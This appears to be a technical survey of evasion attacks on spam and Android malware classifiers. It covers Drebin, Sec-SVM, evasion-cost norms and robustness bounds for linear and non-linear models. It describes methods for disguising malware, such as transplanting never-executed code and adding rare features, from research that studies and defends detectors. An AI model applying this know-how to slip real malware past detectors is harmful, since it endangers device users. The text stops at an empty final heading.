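# Evasion Attacks on Linear and Non-Linear Classifiers, and the Role of Feature Correlation

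## Evasion attacks and how their cost is measured

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained classifier give it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or malicious and harmless software. The attacker changes the input at test time, when the trained classifier is in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training examples. Researchers in image recognition usually call the altered input an adversarial example. The study of evasion began in computer security, where spammers and malware authors want their emails and programs to look harmless.

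Some classifiers can be evaded with smaller changes to the input than others. A common explanation is that linear classifiers are easy to evade because they add up a separate contribution from each feature. If so, non-linear models should force an attacker to make larger changes, particularly where the telltale features tend to occur together. Testing this requires a measure of the size of the changes and a description of what the attacker knows and can alter, both of which are easier to define for a specific detector.

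### Drebin, a detector that adds up features

*DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin inspects an app without running it. It extracts four sets of features from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs: hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system messages the app listens for. It extracts four more sets from the compiled code: calls to restricted functions, the permissions the app actually uses, calls to functions common in malware, and network addresses. Drebin's dataset contained roughly 545,000 different features of these eight kinds, so each app is represented as a list of that many ones and zeros, with a one for each feature present. Nearly all the entries are zeros.

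Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Training gives each feature a weight, and Drebin raises an alarm if the weights of the features present in an app add up to more than a threshold. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate services, the features with the largest weights were a call named sendSMS (1.12), the permission to send messages (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), a second message-sending call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50).

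Arp and colleagues evaluated Drebin on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, counting an app as malicious if at least two of ten commercial scanners flagged it. Drebin caught 94% of the malware and raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless apps. The team released the malicious apps and the extracted features, so others could rebuild the detector and attack the copy. Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2019) trained such a copy to attack in *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, and it caught 92% of the malware.

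Arp and colleagues observed that malicious activity usually shows in combinations of features, and ideally they would have written logical rules to capture them. Such rules are hard to infer from real data, so they used a weighted sum instead, which cannot express that a permission matters only when a certain call is also present. They also conceded that an attacker might lower an app's score by adding harmless-looking features, and hoped to limit the damage by carefully cleaning the training data and retraining frequently.

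### The smallest change that works

Suppose an app has only the five FakeInstaller features above, which give it a score of 3.55, and the threshold is 2 (an invented figure). Removing the sendSMS call lowers the score to 2.43, which is still malicious. Removing the permission to send messages as well lowers it to 1.59, and the app is classified as benign. No single removal is enough, so an attacker who can only remove features needs to remove two. If the attacker can also add features, and one with a weight of −1.6 is available, adding that feature alone is enough.

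Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the general problem in one line:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, c the classifier's label and d a distance between the two inputs. The smallest distance that satisfies the condition is the evasion cost of x. This cost depends on the choice of d, and four measures are most common in the literature. The table applies them to two changes to the input of a detector with three numerical features, such as keyword counts in a document, and then to a detector like Drebin, whose features are only present or absent.

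| Measure | Definition | Change of (3, 4, 0) | Change of (0, 0, 6) | k present/absent features flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features altered | 2 | 1 | k |
| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 7 | 6 | k |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 5 | 6 | √k |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one feature | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The second change is smaller under L0 and L1, and the first is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. A claim that one model is more robust than another is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure. The choice of measure matters less for present/absent features. L0 and L1 both equal the number of flipped features, and L2 is the square root of that number, so all three rank changes in the same order. L-infinity is useless for these features because it equals 1 for any change. Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a separate weight for each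 feature, for cases where some alterations hurt the attacker more than others.

Many experiments instead fix a maximum distance and let the attacker push the score as low as possible within it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) does this because the defender can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The results form a curve showing what share of the malicious inputs gets through at each maximum distance. The Android experiments in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), for example, run from 0 to 30 altered features, with every classifier's threshold set so that it flags 0.5% of legitimate apps. Fixing the false alarm rate matters because any detector becomes harder to evade if its owner tolerates more false alarms.

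If the attacker's search is perfect, the two formulations agree, because the share of inputs that evade at a budget of ten is the share whose evasion cost is ten or less. Most searches are imperfect, so while a successful attack means that the evasion cost is no higher than the change it used, a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Finding the true minimum requires an exact search. Kantchelian and colleagues built one for tree ensembles by translating the problem into a mixed-integer program, a standard form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

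### Four families of classifier

All the models at issue compute a score g(x) and compare it with a threshold. They differ in how the features enter the score.

A linear classifier computes g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where b is a constant. Linear support vector machines, logistic regression and naive Bayes all have this form. Naive Bayes, the classic spam filter, assumes that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail, so it can multiply one probability ratio per word. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

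Kernel machines score an input by comparing it with stored training examples: g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b. The label yᵢ is +1 if example xᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is not, αᵢ is the example's importance, and k measures how similar x is to xᵢ. In the RBF-SVM, the kernel machine that appears most often in this literature, k = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ. For present/absent features, the squared distance is the number of features in which two apps differ. Adding one feature therefore changes the app's similarity to every stored example, by amounts that depend on the app's other features.

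In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an S-shaped curve. The output layer combines the results into a score. Where the curves are flat, even a large change to a feature barely affects the score.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, add or average the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, usually on one feature at a time, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. Because later tests depend on earlier results, a feature can strongly affect the output for one app and have no effect for another.

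### What the attacker knows and can touch

Abaid and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the feature set, and the learning algorithm. Each may be known or unknown, which gives eight kinds of attacker. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, add a fourth part, the trained parameters, such as Drebin's weights. An attacker who knows everything mounts a white-box attack, which defenders study because it is the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model's internals but can often submit inputs and observe the labels. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows its purpose and needs at least a rough idea of its features, since inserting code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only watches behaviour.

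An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate that imitates it and use the surrogate to plan changes to an input. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files using surrogates trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detectors were trained on, and evaded the detectors only slightly less often than they did with full knowledge. Hiding a model's weights therefore gives little protection if the attacker can collect similar data.

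So far the attacker has edited a list of numbers. A real attacker has to edit an app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use the term problem space for the real objects and feature space for their numerical descriptions. The step from an app to its features is a routine computation, but no general procedure leads back. Several apps can share one description, and some descriptions fit no working app. Edits also have by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features: code inserted to gain one useful feature may bring others with it, and these can move the score in either direction. An edit has to satisfy four further conditions:

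- The attacker must have the means to make it automatically.
- The program must still do its job.
- The result must look plausible to a human analyst.
- The edit must survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

This makes any evasion cost harder to interpret. Inserting one block of code might change thirty features with little effort, while a single permission might be impossible to remove. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider a cap on the number of altered features less relevant to attacks on real software. It is less clear how much side effects matter in practice. In preliminary experiments in *PAD* (2023), they did not notably weaken attacks in a refined version of Drebin's feature space. Counting altered features is still a reasonable way to compare two classifiers that use the same features, but it is a poor estimate of an attacker's labour.

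### From spam filters to gradient attacks

The first systematic work concerned spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which each feature the spammer alters has a cost, and they showed how to compute the lowest-cost disguise for a message against naive Bayes. They assumed the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the spammer learn about the filter by sending test messages. Against two linear filters trained on Hotmail data, the median disguise took between 10 and 34 added or obscured words, depending on the filter and the word list, and over half of the disguises had costs within 17% of the minimum. Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the effect of only adding words. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen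 words got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback from the filter, and 30 words were enough when the spammer could send test messages. Before 2010, researchers were already proposing filters with more even weights, so that a few words could not decide the outcome.

Around the same time the idea spread that non-linear classifiers would be safer, and in 2013 a PDF malware detector built on an RBF-SVM seemed to confirm it. That year Biggio and colleagues responded with an attack designed for curved decision boundaries. It uses the gradient, which gives how fast the classifier's score rises as each feature increases. In a linear model the gradient is the weights and is the same for every input, but in a non-linear model it varies, so the attack takes a small step that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats until it reaches the limit on how much the input may change.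 An optional term pulls the altered input towards known harmless examples, in case the attack stalls where the score is nearly flat. The method evaded kernel machines and neural networks, and other researchers, who had started from a different question, soon found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition. Biggio and Roli later called the belief that non-linear classifiers are robust wrong. They are right if the belief is that non-linearity protects a model from attack, but this doesn't settle whether evading a non-linear model takes a larger change.

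### The argument in four premises

The weaker belief has survived. Abaid and colleagues, for instance, hold that replacing Drebin's linear model with a non-linear one makes it more resilient. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. A linear score treats features separately. The sendSMS call adds 1.12 to an app's score whatever else the app contains.
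2. A non-linear score makes the effect of one feature depend on the others.
3. Malicious features occur together. An app that sends premium messages needs both the permission and the call, and the request for the permission automatically adds telephony hardware to the manifest.
4. An attacker who wants to evade a non-linear model must therefore change more features, because altering one leaves the rest of the pattern in place.

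The step to the fourth premise is the doubtful one, because dependence between features can also help the attacker. If a model flags a sample only when the permission and the call appear together, the attacker can evade detection by removing either one.

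## Why linear classifiers are cheap to evade

A linear classifier's score is by definition a sum of separate contributions from each feature, so the smallest change that evades the classifier is very easy to find. The size of that change depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the features.

### The cost formula

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Suppose it labels an input malicious when the score is zero or higher, and the features are numbers the attacker can change freely. Changing the input by r changes the score by w·r, whatever the input was. To bring a malicious score down to zero, the attacker needs w·r = −f(x). The size of the smallest r that satisfies this equation measures how hard evasion is.

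Hölder's inequality, a standard result in analysis, limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

|w·r| ≤ (dual norm of w) × (size of r)

If Lp measures the size of the change, the dual norm is the size of the weights under Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. Some change always reaches the limit, so:

evasion cost = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

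This change only reaches the boundary, so the attacker has to go slightly further to cross it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures the change by its L2 norm, which equals the straight-line distance from the input to the boundary. The table shows three measures of the change for an input that scores 12 on a classifier with two features, weighted 4 and 3.

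| Measure of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Evasion cost | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight: 4 | 12/4 = 3 | lower the first feature by 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: 5 | 12/5 = 2.4 | lower the features by 1.92 and 1.44 |
| L-infinity | sum of the weights' sizes: 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | lower both features by 1.71 |

To minimize the total change (L1), an attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight. To minimize the largest change to any single feature (L∞), the attacker changes every feature that has a nonzero weight by the same amount, since changing more features doesn't increase the maximum. The table has no row for L0, the number of features changed, because that case is trivial. If a feature with a nonzero weight can take any value, changing it far enough always evades the classifier.

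A linear classifier is easy to evade when its scores are small relative to the dual norm of its weights. This norm is the largest absolute weight if the attacker's change is measured by its total across all features, and the sum of the absolute weights if it is measured by the largest change to any one feature. Large weights alone don't make evasion easier, because multiplying all the weights and b by ten multiplies both the score and the norm by ten, so the change needed for evasion stays the same.

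### Sorting is enough for present/absent features

In a detector like Drebin, an attacker can change each feature in only one way, by adding it if it is absent or removing it if it is present. Removing a feature with a positive weight or adding one with a negative weight lowers the score by the size of the weight. To alter as few features as possible, the attacker makes these changes from largest to smallest until the score drops below the threshold. No other selection needs fewer changes, because k changes never lower the score by more than the k largest do. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) attacked Drebin this way in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, skipping any removal that would break the app.

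The method works because each change has the same effect whatever changes came before it, so the attacker never has to try combinations. With 10,000 features there are more than 160 billion possible sets of three, but sorting 10,000 weights takes a fraction of a second, and the same ranking works for every app. If some changes are harder to make than others, the task becomes a knapsack problem (choosing the items with the most total value that fit within a limit), which is harder in theory but usually quick to solve in practice.

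A hypothetical app illustrates how much the distribution of the weights matters. The weights of its 20 features add up to 20 and b is −10, so the app scores +10. The attacker can only remove features.

- **Uneven weights.** Four features have a weight of 4 and the other sixteen have a weight of 0.25. Removing two of the heavy features leaves a score of 2, and removing a third brings it to −2. Three removals are enough.
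- **Even weights.** All twenty features have a weight of 1. Ten removals bring the score to exactly 0, which still counts as malicious, so the attacker needs eleven.

Both classifiers are linear and give the app the same score, yet evading one takes nearly four times as many changes as evading the other. The L1 formula gives 10/4 = 2.5 and 10/1 = 10 changes. The actual numbers are slightly higher because the attacker cannot remove half a feature and must bring the score below zero.

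The distribution of the weights also determines how much an attacker gains from knowing them. An attacker who removed features at random would need about eleven removals on average against either classifier. One who knew the weights would need only three if they were uneven, but still about eleven if they were even.

### Chosen changes and random noise

With numerical features, the gap between a chosen change and a random one can be much wider. Fawzi and colleagues measured it by adding noise of a fixed length in a random direction. They defined an input's noise tolerance as the greatest length at which the label still changes with a probability of no more than ε. For a linear classifier with d features and any ε below 1/12, they proved that

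C₁√d × (average evasion cost) ≤ average noise tolerance ≤ C₂√d × (average evasion cost)

where C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε). If ε is 1%, these constants are about 0.31 and 1.07. With 10,000 features, random noise must therefore be between 31 and 107 times as long as the attacker's change before it flips even 1% of labels.

Only the part of a change that lies along w affects the score. The attacker's change lies entirely along w, whereas a random change is spread over d perpendicular directions, so typically only about 1/√d of its length lies along w. The proof bounds the probability that more than a fraction τ of a random change's length lies along w in the direction that lowers the score. This probability is at most 2 exp(−τ²d/2), which shrinks exponentially as d grows for a fixed τ.

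Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten fours from fives, and it labelled 93% of the test images correctly. They scaled every image to length 1, and the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. A change chosen to flip the label needed an average length of only 0.08, while random noise had to reach 0.97, about twelve times as much. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, which have more pixels, the noise had to be more than twenty times as large as the chosen change.

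The theorem implies that accuracy and resistance to random noise are poor evidence of security. It does not imply that adding features makes a linear classifier easier to evade. In an artificial example from Fawzi and colleagues, the size of the change needed to evade the classifier stayed at 0.1 as d increased, and only the noise tolerance grew. They also used the distance between the averages of the two classes to derive an upper limit on the change needed to evade an accurate linear classifier.

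### Which weights suit which attacker

Spreading the weights evenly helped in the 20-feature example because each removal counted toward the attacker's effort, but it does not help against every attacker. Suppose a malicious input has one strong feature with a value of 1 and 99 weak features with a value of 0.1 each, while a legitimate input has the negatives of these values. Consider two classifiers, both with b = 0. The sparse classifier puts a weight of 1 on the strong feature and ignores the rest, so it gives the malicious input a score of 1. The even classifier puts a weight of 1 on all 100 features, so it gives the same input a score of 1 + 9.9 = 10.9.

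| Measure of the change | Cost of evading the sparse classifier | Cost of evading the even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/1 = 1 | 10.9/1 = 10.9 |
| L2 | 1/1 = 1 | 10.9/10 = 1.09 |
| L-infinity | 1/1 = 1 | 10.9/100 ≈ 0.11 |

Evading the even classifier takes about eleven times as much total change, but only about a ninth as much change per feature if the attacker can change every feature slightly (an L-infinity attack). Each weak feature adds only 0.1 to the score, but it has full weight and the L-infinity attacker can change it along with the others.

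The defender can influence how the weights are distributed by choosing the regulariser, a penalty on the size of the weights. The learning algorithm usually minimises the sum of this penalty and the errors on the training data. A standard support vector machine penalises the L2 norm of the weights. An L-infinity penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the algorithm tends to bring many weights up to the same maximum. An L1 penalty produces a sparse model, in which many weights are exactly zero.

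Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, matched these penalties to attackers using a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. In the theorem, an adversary can shift the training examples by a total amount c to maximize the total error. Shifting one example changes its score by at most the size of the shift times the dual norm of w, so all the shifts together can add at most c times the dual norm to the total error. Under mild conditions the worst case reaches this limit, and training against this adversary is then equivalent to ordinary training with the dual norm as the penalty. The best penalty is L-infinity against an attacker limited in the total change across features, L1 against one limited only in the largest change to any feature, and L2 against one limited in the Euclidean length of the change.

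The theorem fits evasion only approximately, because c is a total for the whole training set, whereas an evader can alter every malicious input. Demontis, Russu and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on two security tasks. The spam filter used the presence or absence of 200 words. The PDF malware detector used counts of 114 keywords, which the attacker could increase up to the highest count in the training data but not decrease, since deleting keywords can break a file. For each task, they trained on 500 randomly chosen samples, attacked the malicious half of another 500 with full knowledge of the model, and repeated this five times.

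On both tasks, the model with the L-infinity penalty lost performance most slowly as the number of changes grew, which is what the theorem predicts for attackers who want to change few features. But the dense model this penalty produces needs more memory and computing time, which matters on a phone. Demontis, Russu and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted mixture of the L1 and L-infinity penalties, called octagonal after the shape of its contours. It produced much sparser models that still resisted evasion reasonably well.

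One measure of how even the weights are is the average size of a weight divided by the size of the largest. It is 1 if all weights are equal, and 0.25 for the uneven classifier in the 20-feature example. On the PDF data, this measure was a poor guide to security. The octagonal model had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but was harder to evade. The attacker could only raise counts, so only the sizes of the negative weights mattered, because those weights lower the score as counts rise. The evenness measure includes all the weights. An estimate of how hard a classifier is to evade should therefore use only the weights the attacker can exploit.

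### The case for sparse weights

Small changes to every feature are the usual threat in image recognition, where an attacker wants to leave no visible trace. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies a linear support vector machine that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the best attack shifts every pixel by the full ε in the direction that hurts the classifier. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so tiny shifts to hundreds of pixels add up. With pixel values between −1 and 1 and ε at 0.25, this attack reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 0%.

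An L1 penalty would address this weakness directly by shrinking the sum of the weights. Marzi and colleagues instead exploited sparsity in the images. They rewrote each image as a combination of wavelets, which are small localised patterns, and kept only the 2% that contributed most. They rebuilt the image from these and passed it to a classifier trained on images treated the same way. An adversarial change spread thinly over the picture falls mostly on the discarded patterns. Accuracy dropped by about 1% when the attacker did not know about this filter, and by about 4% when the attacker did.

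Their analysis supports the result if the change is too weak to alter which patterns survive and the weights behave like independent random numbers. The filter then reduces the effect of the first of these attacks to roughly K/N of its original size, where K is the number of patterns kept and N is the total. The informed attack also took the surviving patterns as fixed, so an attacker who tried to alter which ones survive might do more than 4% damage.

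The objection to even weights applies to detectors with numerical features that an attacker can change slightly, such as packet timings or file sizes. Evening out the weights in these detectors could make them easier to evade. The objection does not apply to Drebin, because its features are only present or absent, so an attacker cannot change all of them slightly.

### A secured version of Drebin

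For Drebin, Demontis, Melis and colleagues built Sec-SVM, a support vector machine with deliberately even weights. It is trained like an ordinary support vector machine, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. If an attacker alters K features, the average drop in score per change is at most the average of the K largest weights, and so at most the largest weight. Tighter limits leave more weights exactly at a limit and reduce how far any single change can lower the score. They chose the limits by testing on held-out data, mainly for detection of ordinary malware and to a small extent for detection under a simulated attack.

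They used the original Drebin collection with a stricter rule that counted an app as malware only if at least five scanners flagged it, which gave 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 on which the attacker could train a surrogate, and tested on the rest. Of more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 that best separated the classes.

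They compared Sec-SVM with standard Drebin and with an earlier way of evening out weights, which averages 50 support vector machines that each see a random half of the features. The attackers differed in what they knew:

- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker has the detector's weights.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, and takes the weights from a surrogate model.
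- **Mimicry.** The attacker knows only the features, and estimates each weight as the difference between how often the feature occurs in malware and in harmless apps.
- **No knowledge.** The attacker runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying.

In the three informed attacks, the attacker added features and sometimes also removed features found in the code. The attacker never removed manifest features, because an app stops working without the permissions it needs.

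Without an attack, the averaged model caught over 96% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, and standard Drebin and Sec-SVM did slightly worse. Every model still detected at least 90% of malware after the DexGuard attack. Attackers with perfect knowledge did far more harm, reducing Drebin's detection rate to 60% with only two changes and Sec-SVM's with fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although fifteen is 7.5 times two. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in Drebin, 1 in the averaged model and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the best single change shifted Drebin's score about five times as much as Sec-SVM's.

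Evenly distributed weights also changed how the attacker modified apps. Against Drebin, the attack mostly added rare features with large negative weights, such as a permission to use stored login credentials, which only 0.05% of malware requests. The weight limits selected for Sec-SVM allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a harmless app, so the attack mostly removed features. It most often removed a call that reads the name of the phone network, which 46% of malware contains. Removing a call from working code is harder than adding an unused permission, so the count of fifteen changes may understate the extra work.

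Mimicry was the weakest of the informed attacks, but after enough changes it produced malware with almost the same features as harmless apps. No classifier can separate apps with identical features, so this weakness comes from Drebin's choice of features, and redistributing the weights cannot fix it.

### Later tests of the secured model

Earlier attacks on Sec-SVM changed only lists of features. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked it with real software, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their attack transplants code from harmless apps into malware, behind conditions that are never true, so the code adds features but never runs. It evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM with every app for which the transplanting tool ran without an error. Most transplants took less than 100 seconds. The attack had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, more than 50 on average, but the resulting apps differed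 little in size and complexity from those that evaded Drebin, so the feature count overstates Sec-SVM's security.

Their data also suggest that spreading weights evenly can substantially reduce detection. Of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in the test set, Drebin caught 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The comparison is rough because Pierazzi and colleagues did not report these counts at a fixed false alarm rate. Still, the loss looks much greater than the slight one in the original study, which used a looser limit on the weights than their 0.25.

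*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) reran this attack and found that its success depended on not testing the apps very thoroughly. The original code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. After one repair, all the apps could be built and installed but crashed on launch, and a second repair made them run. The repaired attack evaded both detectors every time. It changed an average of 20.7 features for Drebin and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, including side-effect features.

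Scano and colleagues also built an attack that makes small, separate edits, such as adding one web address or hiding one call. They tested it on 100 malicious apps against detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017. With full knowledge of the detectors' weights, the attack always succeeded, changing an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. These averages matched the smallest changes they could find by editing the feature lists directly. When they ran 50 of the altered apps on a phone and compared their behaviour with that of the originals, 46 passed.

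How much protection evenly distributed weights give therefore depends on how precisely the attacker can edit. When features were edited separately, evading Sec-SVM took about six times as many feature changes as evading Drebin. With transplanted code, it took only about 1.3 times as many, because each transplant also adds side-effect features. Six changes are also few for an attacker with an automatic tool.

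The difference between Drebin and Sec-SVM disappears when the attacker can make many edits. In another test by Scano and colleagues, the attacker saw only the detector's score and was limited to 40 queries and 300 edits. On one dataset, 94% of the apps evaded Drebin and 96% evaded Sec-SVM. On another, the rates were 96% and 95%.

Drebin and Sec-SVM also appeared in a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors that had to keep false alarms below 1%. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winner, a non-linear detector, as a sequence of neural networks in which conditions checked in order determine which single network gives the final verdict. Against attacks on the feature lists, its results were up to 266% better than the next-best entry's, and it also caught the most unaltered malware. The attacker could query each detector without limit and see its confidence,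 but knew little about its internal design. The sequence was meant to disrupt attacks that improve an app step by step, so DeepTrust may have scored well because the attacker's searches failed, rather than because evading it takes many changes to an app.

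## Does non-linearity raise the cost of evasion?

The second premise, that a non-linear score makes the effect of one feature depend on the others, holds for kernel machines, neural networks and tree ensembles. It is false for non-linear additive models, which can give each feature its own curve but still treat the features separately. It remains to be seen whether the dependence, where it exists, makes a model harder to evade.

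### Ceilings set by the data

Fawzi and colleagues derived upper limits on the average L2 evasion cost that any accurate classifier of a given type can reach, regardless of how it is trained.

For linear classifiers the limit follows from the cost formula, which gives each input an evasion cost of |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Suppose the classifier labels every input correctly and the two classes are equally common. Averaging the cost over both classes cancels b and leaves w·(m₁ − m₋₁) / 2‖w‖, where m₁ is the average malicious input and m₋₁ the average legitimate one. This is never more than half the distance between the two averages:

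average evasion cost ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖

If the class averages lie close together, every accurate linear classifier is easy to evade, whatever its weights. Linear classifiers with higher error rates can be harder to evade. In the extreme case, no attacker can evade a classifier that gives every input the same label.

A quadratic classifier scores products of features, f(x) = Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. Its average score over a class depends on the data only through the averages E[xᵢxⱼ], known as second moments. With one matrix of second moments per class, C₁ and C₋₁, the limit for a perfectly accurate quadratic classifier on balanced classes is

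average evasion cost ≤ √(2K‖C₁ − C₋₁‖*)

The starred norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, a measure of its overall size. K is at least 1 and limits how much more steeply the score can rise in its steepest direction than it can fall. The square root appears because a quadratic score changes with the square of the distance, so an attacker facing a score four times as high needs to move at most twice as far.

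Second moments measure how often features occur together. For present/absent features, E[xᵢxⱼ] is the share of inputs in the class that have both. Suppose half of all malicious apps have both a permission and a call, and the other half have neither. Half of all harmless apps have only the permission, and the other half have only the call. Each feature then occurs in 50% of both classes, so the class averages are identical and no linear classifier can separate the classes. But E[x₁x₂] is 0.5 for malicious apps and 0 for harmless ones, and a quadratic classifier can use that difference.

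Second moments can differ between classes even when the features are independent. If two independent features each occur in 80% of malware and 10% of harmless apps, E[x₁x₂] is 0.64 for malware and 0.01 for harmless apps because both features are more common in malware. Subtracting the product of the two features' averages in each class removes this effect and leaves the covariance.

### Telling vertical lines from horizontal ones

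Fawzi and colleagues illustrate both limits with tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. In the smallest version, each image has four pixels, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, both numbered from top to bottom. They add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. With a = 0.05, a vertical line has pixels of 1.05 on a background of 0.05, and a horizontal line has pixels of 0.95 on a background of −0.05.

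The linear classifier takes half the sum of the pixels and subtracts 1. It scores every vertical image +0.1 and every horizontal image −0.1, so it makes no mistakes. Its weights have length 1, so the evasion cost is 0.1. Darkening each pixel of a vertical image by 0.05 brings the score to zero. The class averages are 0.2 apart, so no accurate linear classifier can have an evasion cost above 0.1.

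The quadratic classifier is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, which factorises as (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). In a vertical image both differences are 1 or both are −1, so the score is 1. In a horizontal image they have opposite signs, so the score is −1. This classifier is also perfectly accurate. To evade it, an attacker has to bring one of the differences to zero, which takes a change of 0.5 to each of two pixels, in opposite directions. This moves the image a Euclidean distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. The theoretical limit is about 2.19, about three times as far.

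The size of the advantage depends on how the change is measured:

| Measure of the change | Cost of evading the linear classifier | Cost of evading the quadratic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| L-infinity | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Evading the quadratic classifier takes a change five to ten times as large under three of the measures, but no larger under L0, because changing one pixel is enough if the attacker can change it by any amount. The example therefore gives little support to the claim that non-linearity forces an attacker to change *more features*.

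The two classifiers also rely on different information. The linear one can use only overall brightness, and if a were zero it could not separate the classes. The quadratic one uses the direction of the line, which an attacker cannot disturb without changing the image a lot. Non-linearity made this stronger signal available, but a model does not have to use it. A quadratic model that also has single-feature terms can reproduce the linear rule exactly, with the same perfect accuracy and an evasion cost of 0.1.

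### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues then compared support vector machines on real images. One task was separating fours from fives, as described earlier, with 2,000 training images. The other used 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. The table gives each model's test error and average L2 evasion cost. The last row gives the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class.

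| Classifier | Error, digits | Cost, digits | Error, photographs | Cost, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF-SVM, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF-SVM, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| Distance between classes | | 0.72 | | 0.39 |

On the digits, evading the non-linear models took a change two to four times as large as evading the linear one. On the photographs, non-linearity hardly helped, and the quadratic model was slightly easier to evade than the linear one even though it made fewer errors.

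The theory explains the linear results better than the rest. Leaving out the allowance for errors, the linear limits are 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, and the linear models came fairly close to them. The quadratic limits are 1.4 and 0.87, far above the measured 0.19 and 0.03. These higher limits allow greater robustness but do not guarantee it. On these tasks they rule out nothing, because they are larger than the distances between the classes. Those distances already limit any model that labels the training images correctly, since turning an image into the nearest example of the other class must change its label.

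Fawzi and colleagues read their results as evidence that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. They tested this further on convolutional neural networks, the standard networks for images, with one, two and three hidden layers. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. The second layer raised the evasion cost considerably, but the third added little, and making a one-layer network more flexible by widening it had almost no effect. Two much deeper networks, with 16 and 19 layers, had the same evasion cost, about 0.3% of the length of the image.

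### When the search fails

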